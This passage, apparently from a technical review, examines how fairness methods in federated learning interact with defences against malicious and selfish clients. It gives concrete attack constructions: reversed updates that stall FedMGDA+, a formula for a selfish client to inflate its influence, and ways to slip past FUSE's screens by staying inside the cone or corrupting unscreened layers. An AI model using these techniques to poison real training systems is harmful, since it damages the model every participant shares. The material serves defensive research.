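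The scaling test used CIFAR-10 and ran for 1,500 rounds. Scaling harmed every method that didn't normalise updates, most of all q-FedAvg. Hu and colleagues also tried normalising the updates in q-FedAvg, but found the result too unstable to include, especially under attack. To their surprise, FedMGDA+ did slightly better with the attacker than without. This may be because normalising removes a scale factor exactly only when each client takes a single local step. Over many steps, a larger loss acts like a larger learning rate and also changes the update's direction. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they weakened the attacker by having 20% of clients take part per round instead of their usual 10%.

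### Attacking the direction

Normalising limits an update's length, but the client still chooses its direction. Suppose nine honest clients all return the same unit update $u$ and a tenth returns $-u$. With unrestricted weights, FedMGDA+ gives half the weight to the attacker and half to the other nine combined, so the average is zero and the model doesn't move. Equal weights would have given $0.9u - 0.1u = 0.8u$. FedMGDA+ does worse here than simple averaging of the normalised updates because it chooses the weights that make the average shortest, which gives extra weight to an update that opposes the others.

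This attack works even when the honest updates disagree. If the attacker returns the reverse of any weighted average of them, some weighted average of all ten updates is zero, so training stops. The rule lets every client veto an update, which protects honest clients from harm but also lets dishonest ones block training.

A random update has a milder effect. In a model with many parameters, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any other. If the honest clients agree, the random update gets half the weight, so the honest clients improve at half speed and the model also drifts in a random direction. If the honest updates are also perpendicular to each other, the random one gets an equal share of 10%, so a lone attacker has the most influence when the honest clients are most alike.

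With unrestricted weights and true gradients from the honest clients, FedMGDA+ still produces a combined direction that never opposes any participant's update. An attacker can stall training or push the model in a direction that doesn't help honest participants, but a small enough step will not raise any honest participant's loss. FedAvg lacks this protection, and neither method protects clients absent from the round.

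The limit $\epsilon$, which keeps each client's weight near its starting value, reduces an attacker's ability to stall training. With ten participants and equal starting weights, no client can have a weight above $0.1 + \epsilon$. If the honest clients all return $u$ and the attackers all return $-u$, the length of the combined direction is:

| Attackers among ten | $\epsilon = 0$ | $\epsilon = 0.05$ | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | Unrestricted |
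|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, $f$ attackers among $m$ participants can stop training if $f(1/m + \epsilon)$ is at least one half. A smaller $\epsilon$ is therefore safer against attackers, but it gives less protection to honest clients with unusual data. In the earlier three-client example, the client with unusual data began to benefit only when $\epsilon$ passed about 0.11.

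There seems to be no published test of FedMGDA+, or of any other rule based on MGDA, against reversed or coordinated updates. The results above are derived from the formula in a simplified case, and real updates would give less tidy numbers. The nearest experiment is in *Efficient Federated Learning against Byzantine Attacks and Data Heterogeneity* (2024), which averages normalised gradients without searching for a common direction. That method performed well against reversed and random updates when the attack was weak. It corresponds to the $\epsilon = 0$ column, so its results are not evidence about the other columns.

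Hu and colleagues conclude that their method is robust to additive and multiplicative manipulation, and their algebra and experiments support this. They also claim reasonable robustness against adversarial attacks in practice, but that claim is too broad because one reversed update can stall the method.

### Selfish clients

A selfish client may cheat to make the shared model suit its own data, with any harm to others a side effect. *FairRFL* (Augello, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a healthcare provider with rare data that wants a model tuned to its patients.

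Under q-FFL, such a client could simply inflate its loss. Under FedAvg it has to alter its update. Suppose $m$ clients have equal weight, the selfish client's true update is $u_s$, and the others' updates average $u_o$. It sends

$$\hat u_s = u_o + \phi m\,(u_s - u_o)$$

and the server's average becomes $\phi u_s + (1-\phi) u_o$. The selfishness level $\phi$ is the share of the result that the client takes for itself. At $\phi = 1/m$ it is honest, and at $\phi = 1$ the shared model becomes its own local model, which would make taking part pointless. The client doesn't know $u_o$, but it can estimate it from how the shared model moved in earlier rounds. In Augello and colleagues' experiments, the cosine between the estimated and the true combined update was around 0.8.

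The experiments used CIFAR-10 and WISDM-W, a dataset for recognising physical activities from sensor readings. Each of the 50 clients had data from only two classes. A single selfish client raised its own accuracy by up to 39% and more than quadrupled the variance across clients. It did the most damage in the last third of training, when the model was close to convergence and the other clients' updates were probably easier to predict. When the clients all had the same mix of classes, selfishness had almost no effect, because the same model suited them all.

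With 15 selfish clients, each tried to cancel the others' influence, and none gained much. As $\phi$ rose, accuracy fell for all clients, including the selfish ones, to as low as 18.9% with no defence. Augello and colleagues assumed that the selfish clients acted independently, so a colluding group might do better.

They also tested a variant of q-FFL in which each client adjusts its own $q$. Selfish clients inflated their reported losses to match their longer updates. A single selfish client did about as well as under FedAvg. With 15 selfish clients, the variant made training more stable at low $\phi$, but on WISDM-W it made the damage worse at high $\phi$. Weighting by loss therefore does not reliably protect against selfish clients.

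An effective selfish update is usually longer than an honest one, because averaging the other clients' differing updates gives a short $u_o$. Augello and colleagues argue that it is always longer, which would make normalisation a natural remedy, but a shorter update can also work. For example, if $u_o = (1, 0)$ and the selfish client's true update is $(0.5, 0)$, the client doubles its influence by sending $(0, 0)$.

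Their five-client example also suggests how a selfish client would fare under FedMGDA+. The four normal updates are $(0.95, 0.55)$, $(-0.20, 0.90)$, $(-0.60, 0.55)$ and $(-1.20, 0.10)$, and the selfish client's true update is $(0.40, 0.90)$. At $\phi = 0.5$ it sends $(1.39, 1.47)$ instead, which moves the FedAvg result from $(-0.13, 0.60)$ to $(0.07, 0.71)$. With normalised updates and unrestricted weights, sending this false update does not change the FedMGDA+ result, because the shortest average depends only on the two updates furthest apart in direction, which are the first and last normal updates.

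To have any effect, the selfish client would have to send a more extreme direction than either of those. That would turn the combined direction towards its own update but also shorten it. A turn of 10 degrees would cut the length from 0.30 to 0.13. The selfish client would therefore slow its own progress too, which may be enough to discourage it but would not deter a client trying to sabotage training.

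### Attacks on fairness between groups

Other work, starting with early examples such as *Attacks on fairness in Federated Learning* (2023), studies attackers who make a model treat demographic groups unequally. In *PFAttack* (2024), a single attacker made the model more biased, with no loss of accuracy, under several training methods meant to prevent such bias. In *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning*, Kasyap, Fang and colleagues (2025) had one malicious client train for both accuracy and bias. On the Adult data under FedAvg, this widened the gap between groups' rates of favourable predictions from 0.37 to 0.44, while accuracy rose slightly. As a defence, Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026), in *Fairis*, give less weight to clients with more biased models. They assume that clients report their own bias honestly, so a false report would defeat the method much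 as a false loss defeats q-FFL.

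## Combining fairness with defences: screening updates and personal models

An operator who fears dishonest clients can screen updates, discarding suspicious ones before the server combines the rest. Screening is hard to combine with q-FFL, in which each client multiplies its gradient by $F_k^q$. A client with a high loss therefore sends a longer update, and many screening rules treat long or unusual updates as suspicious. Some defences penalise a high loss directly. The loss-trend method of Bhaskar and colleagues lowers a client's weight if its reported loss stays high, whereas q-FFL raises it.

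### Defences that discard rare data

A defence can harm an honest client even when nobody is attacking. *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?* (Rance and Svoboda, 2025) shows this with six honest clients that learn the OR function, which returns 1 if at least one of two input bits is 1. Half of each client's examples have the input (0, 0). The other half have (0, 1) for five clients and (1, 0) for the sixth, so (1, 0) makes up only 8% of the data.

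They applied two standard defences. Krum drops updates that are far from their nearest neighbours. For each parameter, trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest client values and averages the rest.

| Rule | All data | Five similar clients | Client with rare data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 92% | 100% | 50% |
| Krum | 92% | 100% | 50% |

Both defences wrongly classified the sixth client as an attacker, and the final model never learned that client's rare input. Giving the client more weight would not have helped, because its update never reached the average.

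The same example shows why no rule that only compares updates can always avoid this mistake. Suppose the task were to copy the second bit instead. The five similar clients' examples would not change, since (0, 0) still gives 0 and (0, 1) still gives 1, but the sixth client's claim that (1, 0) gives 1 would be false. The server would receive the same updates in both cases, so it could not tell whether the sixth client was honest or harmful without other information, such as labelled examples of its own.

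The example is extreme, and the effect on real data can be small. On census records, the accuracy gap between common and uncommon data grew by a median of 0.5 points under Krum and 2 points under trimmed mean. But it grew by 52 points under a third defence, which limits the length of updates and adds a little noise.

Going without a defence can be much worse. Rance and Svoboda also had a single malicious client train for high accuracy on two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and low accuracy on the others. With no defence, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 17.9%, and the gap between the two sets of classes widened by 85 points. With Krum as the defence, the gap widened by only 6 points, though accuracy still fell to 63.8%.

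They also tried rejecting any update that made the model less fair in the current round. This almost stopped the attack, but in another small example it excluded an honest client with a rare input. Training sometimes has to make the model less fair before it can become fairer, and the rule prevents this.

### H-nobs: dropping the longest updates

*H-nobs* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) combines q-FFL with one of the simplest screening rules. Each honest client sends $g_k = F_k^q \nabla F_k$, the gradient of its own term in the q-FFL objective. The server drops the longest updates, a fixed share $s$ of the total, and averages the rest.

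A malicious update that survives this rule can do only limited harm. Let $\rho$ be the share of malicious clients, $G$ the server's average and $\nabla H$ the average that the server would get if everyone were honest. Let $\sigma$ be the largest distance from any honest client's $g_k$ to $\nabla H$. If the server drops at least as many updates as there are malicious clients, and at most half of the clients are malicious, then

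$$\lVert G - \nabla H\rVert \le \frac{2\rho}{1-s}\lVert\nabla H\rVert + \sigma$$

The proof uses the fact that no surviving update is longer than the longest honest one, whose length is at most $\lVert\nabla H\rVert + \sigma$. A malicious surviving update is therefore at most $2\lVert\nabla H\rVert + \sigma$ away from $\nabla H$. At most a fraction $\rho/(1-s)$ of the surviving updates are malicious, and the honest ones are within $\sigma$ of $\nabla H$.

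Zhou and colleagues give an example that almost reaches the bound. Three clients have gradients of 4, 5 and 6, so $\nabla H = 5$ and $\sigma = 1$. The second client is malicious and sends −5.98 instead of 5. The server drops the longest update, which is now the honest 6, and keeps the attacker's. It averages 4 and −5.98 to get −0.99, which is 5.99 away from the correct value, just under the bound of 6.

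For training to make progress, the error must stay smaller than the gradient, so $2\rho/(1-s)$ must be below 1. Since $s$ is at least $\rho$, fewer than a third of clients can be malicious. For strongly convex losses, Zhou and colleagues prove convergence to a neighbourhood of the best model under a stricter limit.

Even when fewer than a third of clients are malicious, the theorem for non-convex losses does not guarantee convergence to a stationary point. With the most favourable choice of the theorem's free constant, the bound on the gradient's typical length settles at $\sigma/(1 - 2\rho/(1-s))$. That is $2\sigma$ if 20% of clients are malicious and the server drops 20% of updates, and $7\sigma$ if both shares are 30%. The more the clients differ, the larger $\sigma$ is, so the guarantee is weakest where fairness is most needed. Zhou and colleagues call the fairness of H-nobs certified,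 but their theorems concern the q-FFL objective, not how even accuracy is across clients.

They measured evenness in experiments. They split a set of emails among 20 clients, of which eight held only spam and twelve held none, and trained a logistic regression model. Each cell gives accuracy followed by the variance of accuracy across clients, with no attack:

| $q$ | No screening | 10% dropped | 20% dropped | 30% dropped |
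|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.5%, 480 | 92.7%, 389 | 92.5%, 396 | 92.2%, 392 |
| 1 | 91.3%, 269 | 92.0%, 327 | 91.9%, 331 | 91.1%, 349 |
| 2 | 86.9%, 156 | 89.5%, 253 | 89.0%, 243 | 88.9%, 260 |

Raising $q$ from 0 to 1 lowered the variance by 211 without screening, but by only 65 when screening dropped 20% of updates. On a dataset of law students split by sex, screening shrank the reduction from 206 to 61. Screening therefore cancelled about two-thirds of the benefit of q-FFL in both cases, with accuracy about the same or slightly higher.

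With four malicious clients out of 20, H-nobs had the highest worst-case accuracy across five attack settings, at 81.5%, compared with 71.1% for q-FFL with trimmed mean and 61.1% for q-FFL with no defence. Krum reached only 62.8% even without an attack, probably because each client held a single class and honest updates formed two separate groups. When the malicious clients flipped their labels, however, trimmed mean had higher accuracy than H-nobs (87.9% against 81.5%) and lower variance (61 against 220). The variance under H-nobs ranged from 72 to 437 depending on the attack, and Zhou and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about fairness under attack.

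### Dropping the shortest updates too, and learning the weights

In *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning*, Basharat, Bian and colleagues (2025) drop the shortest updates as well as the longest, since an attacker can pass H-nobs by sending a very small update. Clients also add random noise to protect their privacy. Very small updates are a minor threat under averaging, because they shorten the server's step but can hardly change its direction. Dropping them does little harm to fairness, since under q-FFL the shortest updates tend to come from clients with low losses. The rule still conflicts with fairness because it also drops the longest updates.

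In a test on the same spam data with random malicious updates and $q = 1$, two-sided screening had an accuracy of 92.0% and a variance of 116, against 89.1% and 350 for one-sided screening. The two methods may not have been tested under the same conditions, because at $q = 0$ and $q = 0.5$ the accuracies and variances for one-sided screening are identical to those that Zhou and colleagues published for 20% screening on a different split of the data with no attack.

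In *FedAA*, He, Chen and Zhang (2025) let the server learn how much weight to give each client. The server computes the distance between every pair of client models and keeps a chosen percentage of the clients, those whose models are closest to all the others. A reinforcement-learning agent, a program that improves by trial and error, then sets the weights of those clients. Its reward is the accuracy of the combined model on a small labelled dataset held by the server, such as 100 images of each digit.

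The percentage of clients the server keeps controls the balance between safety and fairness. On CIFAR-10 with 20% malicious clients, average accuracy and evenness were both best when the server kept 80% of clients, and both worsened sharply when it kept more. When it kept fewer, it excluded honest clients, and accuracy generally fell.

This method protects only the clients whose data resemble the server's dataset. When He and colleagues made two CIFAR-10 classes ten times as large as the others in that dataset, the spread of accuracy across clients rose from 0.024 to 0.043. The initial selection by distance also works against badly served clients, because q-FFL by design puts an honest client with a high loss far from the others.

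### FUSE: what honest updates still have in common

*FUSE* is the most developed attempt to screen q-FFL updates without punishing high losses. It assumes that each client sends only the product $u_k = F_k^q \Delta_k$, where $\Delta_k$ is its ordinary update after one training step. The client does not report its loss $F_k$ separately, because doing so would reveal more about its data.

In this setting, the length of an update cannot reveal whether a client is cheating. For any $\lambda > 0$,

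$$(\lambda F)^q\,(\lambda^{-q}\Delta) = F^q\Delta$$

At $q = 1$, a client with a loss of 2 and an ordinary update of length 1 sends the same vector as a client with a loss of 0.5 and an update of length 4 in the same direction. So a long update may come from an honest client that the model serves badly or from an attacker who scaled up an ordinary update.

The direction of the update contains more information, under one assumption about how clients differ. Suppose that the clients have different mixes of classes, but that the examples within each class follow the same distribution everywhere. Let $p_{kc}$ be the share of class $c$ in client $k$'s data, $\ell_c$ the model's loss on class $c$, and $g_c$ the update that examples of class $c$ alone would produce. Apart from sampling error, both the client's loss and its update are then mixtures:

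$$F_k = \sum_c p_{kc}\,\ell_c, \qquad \Delta_k = \sum_c p_{kc}\, g_c$$

The shares $p_{kc}$ are never negative and add up to 1. After the client multiplies by $F_k^q$, it sends

$$u_k = \sum_c a_{kc}\, g_c, \qquad a_{kc} = F_k^q\, p_{kc}$$

The coefficients $a_{kc}$ are still never negative, but they now add up to $F_k^q$. All combinations of the class directions $g_c$ with nonnegative coefficients form a cone, a region that contains every positive multiple of each of its points. Honest updates lie in this cone whatever the clients' losses are.

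Take two classes with $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (0, 1)$, losses of 1 and 3, and $q = 1$:

| Sender | Update | Sum of coefficients | Share outside the cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, 75% class 1 | (1.125, 0.375) | 1.5 | 0 |
| Honest, 25% class 1 | (0.625, 1.875) | 2.5 | 0 |
| Attacker, multiplies the 25% client's update by five | (3.125, 9.375) | 12.5 | 0 |
| Attacker, reverses the 25% client's update | (−0.625, −1.875) | 0 | 100% |
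| Attacker, pretends to hold only class 1 | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 |

The sum of coefficients reveals the multiplied update, and the distance from the cone reveals the reversed one. Neither measure detects an attacker whose update looks like a plausible mix of classes.

### The two screens

The server needs a small set of labelled examples that it trusts, 20 per class in the main experiments. A round then runs as follows:

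1. The server uses these examples to compute each class direction $g_c$ and each class loss $\ell_c$ under the current model.
2. For every update it finds the non-negative coefficients $\hat a_k$ whose combination of class directions comes closest to the update.
3. It records two numbers, the sum of the coefficients $L_k$ and the share of the update's squared length that the combination leaves unexplained:
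$$L_k = \sum_c \hat a_{kc}, \qquad D_k = \frac{\lVert u_k - \sum_c \hat a_{kc}\, g_c\rVert^2}{\lVert u_k\rVert^2}$$
4. The scale screen rejects updates whose $L_k$ is more than 2.5 times the median, up to a total of $f$, the number of malicious clients that the operator expects.
5. If it has rejected fewer than $f$, the cone screen rejects the updates with the largest $D_k$ until the total is $f$.
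6. The server divides each remaining client's coefficients by their sum to estimate its class mix, and uses the class losses to estimate its loss $\tilde F_k$. It then takes the step
$$w^{t+1} = w^t + \frac{\sum_k u_k}{\sum_k \max(1, \tilde F_k^q)}$$

The denominator changes only the length of the step. It stops high losses from making the step too long, much as the curvature term does in q-FedAvg.

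*FUSE* includes a proof that the screens remove exactly the malicious clients if the operator sets $f$ correctly and every malicious update either has a large enough sum of coefficients or lies further outside the cone than any honest one. It also requires the honest clients' sums to stay within a factor of about 1.6 of their median. Because $L_k$ is roughly $F_k^q$, this limits how unequal the honest losses can be. The scale screen treats an honest client as suspicious if its loss is more than 2.5 times the median at $q = 1$, or more than 20% above the median at $q = 5$, the value that Li and colleagues chose for the Vehicle data.

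### How well FUSE worked

The experiments used CIFAR-10, MNIST, EMNIST-Balanced (handwritten letters and digits in 47 classes) and AGNews (news articles in four categories). A Dirichlet split with $\alpha = 1$ divided each dataset among 100 honest clients. Each round included ten of them and four malicious clients. All runs used $q = 1$, and FUSE was given the number of attackers.

The attackers used seven methods. They reversed the average honest update, reversed and tripled it, sent random numbers, or multiplied the update of the highest-loss honest client by five. The other three were ALIE, Min-Max and the similar Min-Sum, which hide harmful updates within the normal spread. The worst-attack accuracy is the lowest of the seven results for each of five random starting points, so it assumes that the attacker picks the most damaging method. The best rival was Krum on AGNews and FLTrust on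 the other datasets. FLTrust checks updates against one that the server computes on its trusted data.

| Dataset | H-nobs | Best rival | FUSE | FUSE, worst 10% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.2% | 43.8% | 73.9% | 63.6% |
| MNIST | 14.8% | 88.5% | 92.4% | 87.1% |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 28.7% | 61.2% | 78.3% | 70.0% |
| AGNews | 26.7% | 64.4% | 77.8% | 63.8% |

Under attack, FUSE beat the best rival by 3.9 to 30.1 points. The averages exclude runs that collapsed, including one FUSE run on AGNews and two or three H-nobs runs on each dataset, so the H-nobs figures are, if anything, too high. Without an attack, FUSE was 0.3 points ahead of the best rival on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 to 2.6 points behind on the other datasets.

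A screen could get results like these by discarding every unusual client. To test for this, the experiments recorded how many honest updates each method rejected among the fifth with the highest losses, and how many malicious updates it caught, over the first 300 rounds. They also included BOBA, an earlier method that assumes coefficients that add up to 1:

| Dataset | High-loss honest rejected: H-nobs | BOBA | FUSE | Malicious rejected: H-nobs | BOBA | FUSE |
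|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 35.0% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 63.3% | 27.1% | 98.7% |
| MNIST | 35.7% | 5.6% | 1.7% | 61.1% | 36.8% | 96.1% |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 24.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 66.1% | 14.3% | 99.8% |
| AGNews | 22.2% | 0.0% | 9.7% | 68.6% | 29.7% | 85.7% |

H-nobs rejected between 22% and 36% of the honest updates that q-FFL is meant to strengthen. BOBA accepted them, but it also accepted most attackers' updates. BOBA assumes that the coefficients of an honest update add up to 1, which is false when $q > 0$. On MNIST, where the typical loss was 0.24, they add up to about 0.24, and forcing them to add up to 1 gave a worse fit than predicting an update of zero.

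Removing either screen weakened the defence against at least one attack. In a single CIFAR-10 run, accuracy under multiplied updates fell from 79.0% to 52.4% without the scale screen, and accuracy under Min-Max fell from 79.3% to 36.7% without the cone screen. A different test worked better than the cone against reversed updates on MNIST, where FUSE caught only 58% of them and a version that required the coefficients to add up to 1 caught 92%.

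### Where FUSE fails

On AGNews, FUSE caught none of the ALIE updates in the first 300 rounds of training and instead rejected honest clients, including 68% of those with the highest losses. The attack lowered accuracy by only 3.7 points, so an operator who watched accuracy alone might not notice that the defence was removing the clients it was meant to protect.

FUSE also requires the operator to set $f$, the expected number of attackers. With $f = 4$ and no attackers, it still rejects four of the ten participants in every round. Average accuracy barely changes, but the 20% of clients with the highest losses keep only 53% to 79% of their weight. If the operator expects two attackers and there are four, accuracy on MNIST under the worst attack falls from 92% to 82%. A rule that rejects only clear outliers spared more honest clients when there was no attack, but it caught about 71% to 79%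 of attackers instead of 88% to 97%.

The server seems to need little trusted data. On MNIST, cutting the labelled examples from 20 per class to one lowered worst-attack accuracy by only two points. But the examples must cover every class. If a client holds a kind of data that the server lacks, its update will probably lie outside the cone, and the server will treat it like Rance and Svoboda's sixth client.

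The assumption that each class looks the same on every client is a more serious limit. On CIFAR-10, FUSE tolerated changes in lighting, rotation and image quality, and its accuracy under the worst attack stayed within a point of its accuracy without an attack. But the clients in those tests still agreed on the labels. If honest clients label the same input differently, as in the synthetic data on which Li and colleagues tested q-FFL, an honest update may not be a mixture of the server's class directions. The experiments do not cover this case, in which a shared model has the most trouble serving everyone.

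An attacker can also exploit the parts of an update that are not screened. For the image models, FUSE screened only the last layer. When attackers copied the average honest values in that layer and sent reversed, enlarged values in all the others, training collapsed on all three image datasets. Screening every layer did not prevent the collapse on CIFAR-10.

Attackers who know the rule can stay inside the cone, like the client in the worked example that pretends to hold only class 1. In tests on CIFAR-10, such an attack lowered FUSE's final accuracy from 82.4% to 65.6%. The damage was larger midway through training, when accuracy was 20.9% with the attack and 54.1% without it. A better threshold would not fix this, because the updates pass both tests. The main experiments also had each client take only one step per round. With five local steps on MNIST, honest updates moved away from the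 cone, and the worst attack lowered accuracy by 4.6 points instead of 1.6.

### Ditto: give each client its own model

These methods all try to make one shared model both fair and safe. In *Ditto*, Li, Hu and colleagues argue that relying on a single shared model causes the conflict between the two goals. When clients' data differ, a single model can serve unusual clients only if they have more influence over it, which also makes it easier to attack. If each client has its own model, the shared one no longer has to suit everyone.

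Ditto trains a shared model $w^*$ in any of the usual ways and gives client $k$ a personal model $v_k$ that solves

$$\min_{v_k}\; F_k(v_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert v_k - w^*\rVert^2$$

The first term fits the client's own data, and the second pulls the personal model towards the shared one. Each client trains alone at $\lambda = 0$, and the personal models approach the shared model as $\lambda$ grows.

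The solver adds one step to an ordinary round. A selected client receives the shared model $w^t$, trains a copy of it as in FedAvg and returns the update. It also moves its personal model a few steps by

$$v_k \leftarrow v_k - \eta\left(\nabla F_k(v_k) + \lambda (v_k - w^t)\right)$$

The personal model stays on the device, so the method adds computation and storage but no communication. An operator can instead finish training the shared model before fitting the personal models. Li, Hu and colleagues found that this works less well under a strong attack than training both together, perhaps because the shared model becomes corrupted gradually and personal models trained alongside it can learn from it while it is still good.

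A simple case shows how $\lambda$ protects a client. Suppose the model is a single number and the client's loss is $\frac12(v - \bar x_k)^2$, where $\bar x_k$ is the average of its data. The best personal model is then

$$v_k = \frac{\bar x_k + \lambda w^*}{1 + \lambda}$$

If attackers move the shared model by 10, the personal model moves by 0.9 at $\lambda = 0.1$, by 5 at $\lambda = 1$ and by 9.1 at $\lambda = 10$.

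A low $\lambda$ limits the damage, but it makes the client rely on its own data. For this one-number model, Li, Hu and colleagues derive the best value. Let each of $K$ clients have $n$ data points with noise variance $\sigma^2$, and let the clients' true values have variance $\tau^2$. If $K_a$ clients are malicious and their values have a larger variance $\tau_a^2$, then

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\sigma^2/n}{\tau^2 + \dfrac{K_a\,(\tau_a^2 - \tau^2)}{K(K-1)}}$$

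This $\lambda^*$ gives the lowest average error and the most even errors of any $\lambda$, so fairness and robustness do not conflict within this model. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, $\tau^2 = 0.1$, ten data points per client and no attackers, $\lambda^*$ is 1. If 20 of 101 clients are malicious with $\tau_a^2 = 100$, it falls to about 0.34. More data, greater differences between clients and stronger attacks all favour a lower $\lambda$. Li, Hu and colleagues extend the result to a class of linear regression problems, but not to neural networks or attackers who choose their updates freely.

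### What personal models gained in tests

Li, Hu and colleagues compared Ditto with a shared model, with models that clients trained alone, and with tilting. Tilting lost far more accuracy than plain averaging when clients trained on random labels. They report that, averaged across datasets and attacks, Ditto was about 6 percentage points more accurate than the strongest defence they tried. With honest clients, it was about 5 percentage points more accurate than tilting, and the variance in accuracy across clients was about 10% lower.

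The figures below are average accuracies on the honest clients:

| Dataset and attack | Malicious clients | Shared model | Training alone | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, none | 0% | 91.1% | 87.6% | 94.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random labels | 50% | 85.5% | 87.6% | 93.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, model replacement | 50% | 27.5% | 87.6% | 87.3% |
| FEMNIST, none | 0% | 80.4% | 62.8% | 83.4% |
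| FEMNIST, random labels | 50% | 72.7% | 62.7% | 76.2% |
| FEMNIST, random updates | 50% | 70.3% | 62.7% | 70.0% |
| FEMNIST, model replacement | 20% | 31.4% | 62.0% | 61.3% |

Ditto's advantage was largest under moderate attacks. When half the FEMNIST clients sent random updates, it did no better than the shared model. Under the strongest model-replacement attacks, it did no better than each client training its own model alone. In those cases the shared model was of little use, and clients would have done as well without it.

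Ditto's results also relied on Li, Hu and colleagues' assumption that clients could tell whether an attack was strong. Clients chose $\lambda$ on their own validation data, but from a lower range if it was. Some of Ditto's gain came from personalisation in general. On FEMNIST with honest clients, the shared model reached 80.4% and Ditto 83.6%. In the same test, continuing to train the finished shared model on each client's own data gave 81.5%, about a third of Ditto's gain.

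### Where personal models do not help

He and colleagues criticise Ditto for leaving the shared model as exposed as before. In their tests, accuracy under Ditto collapsed when more than 20% of clients sent reversed updates. In the *FUSE* tests on CIFAR-10, Ditto's accuracy fell from 81.7% with no attack to 33.7% under Min-Max and 15.6% under random updates. When attackers reversed their updates, average accuracy was still 75.1%, but the worst-served tenth of clients had only 24.6%, so personal models did not keep accuracy even across clients.

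An operator can reduce this weakness by also defending the shared model. Limiting the length of updates raised Ditto's accuracy on FEMNIST from 69.5% to 81.3% when 10% of clients attempted model replacement. With 80% of clients training on random labels, the same defence lowered accuracy slightly, from 66.9% to 64.5%. A defence can also still exclude clients with rare data from the shared model, though this harms them less because they keep what they learn from their own data.

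Clients with little data benefit least from personal models. In the one-number model, a client with a single data point and the variances above has a best $\lambda$ of 10 when no one is malicious, so 91% of its personal model comes from the shared one. If the shared model serves that client badly, or an attacker has corrupted it, the client has too little data to correct it. Training alone can also be less accurate than using the shared model, by 17.6 points on FEMNIST.

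Personal models also don't help people who have never been clients, such as a hospital that buys the finished model or a new phone owner. These people get the shared model, with any uneven performance or damage it has. A phone that takes part once in thousands of rounds has few chances to train a personal model alongside the shared one, though it could still adapt the finished model to its own data.
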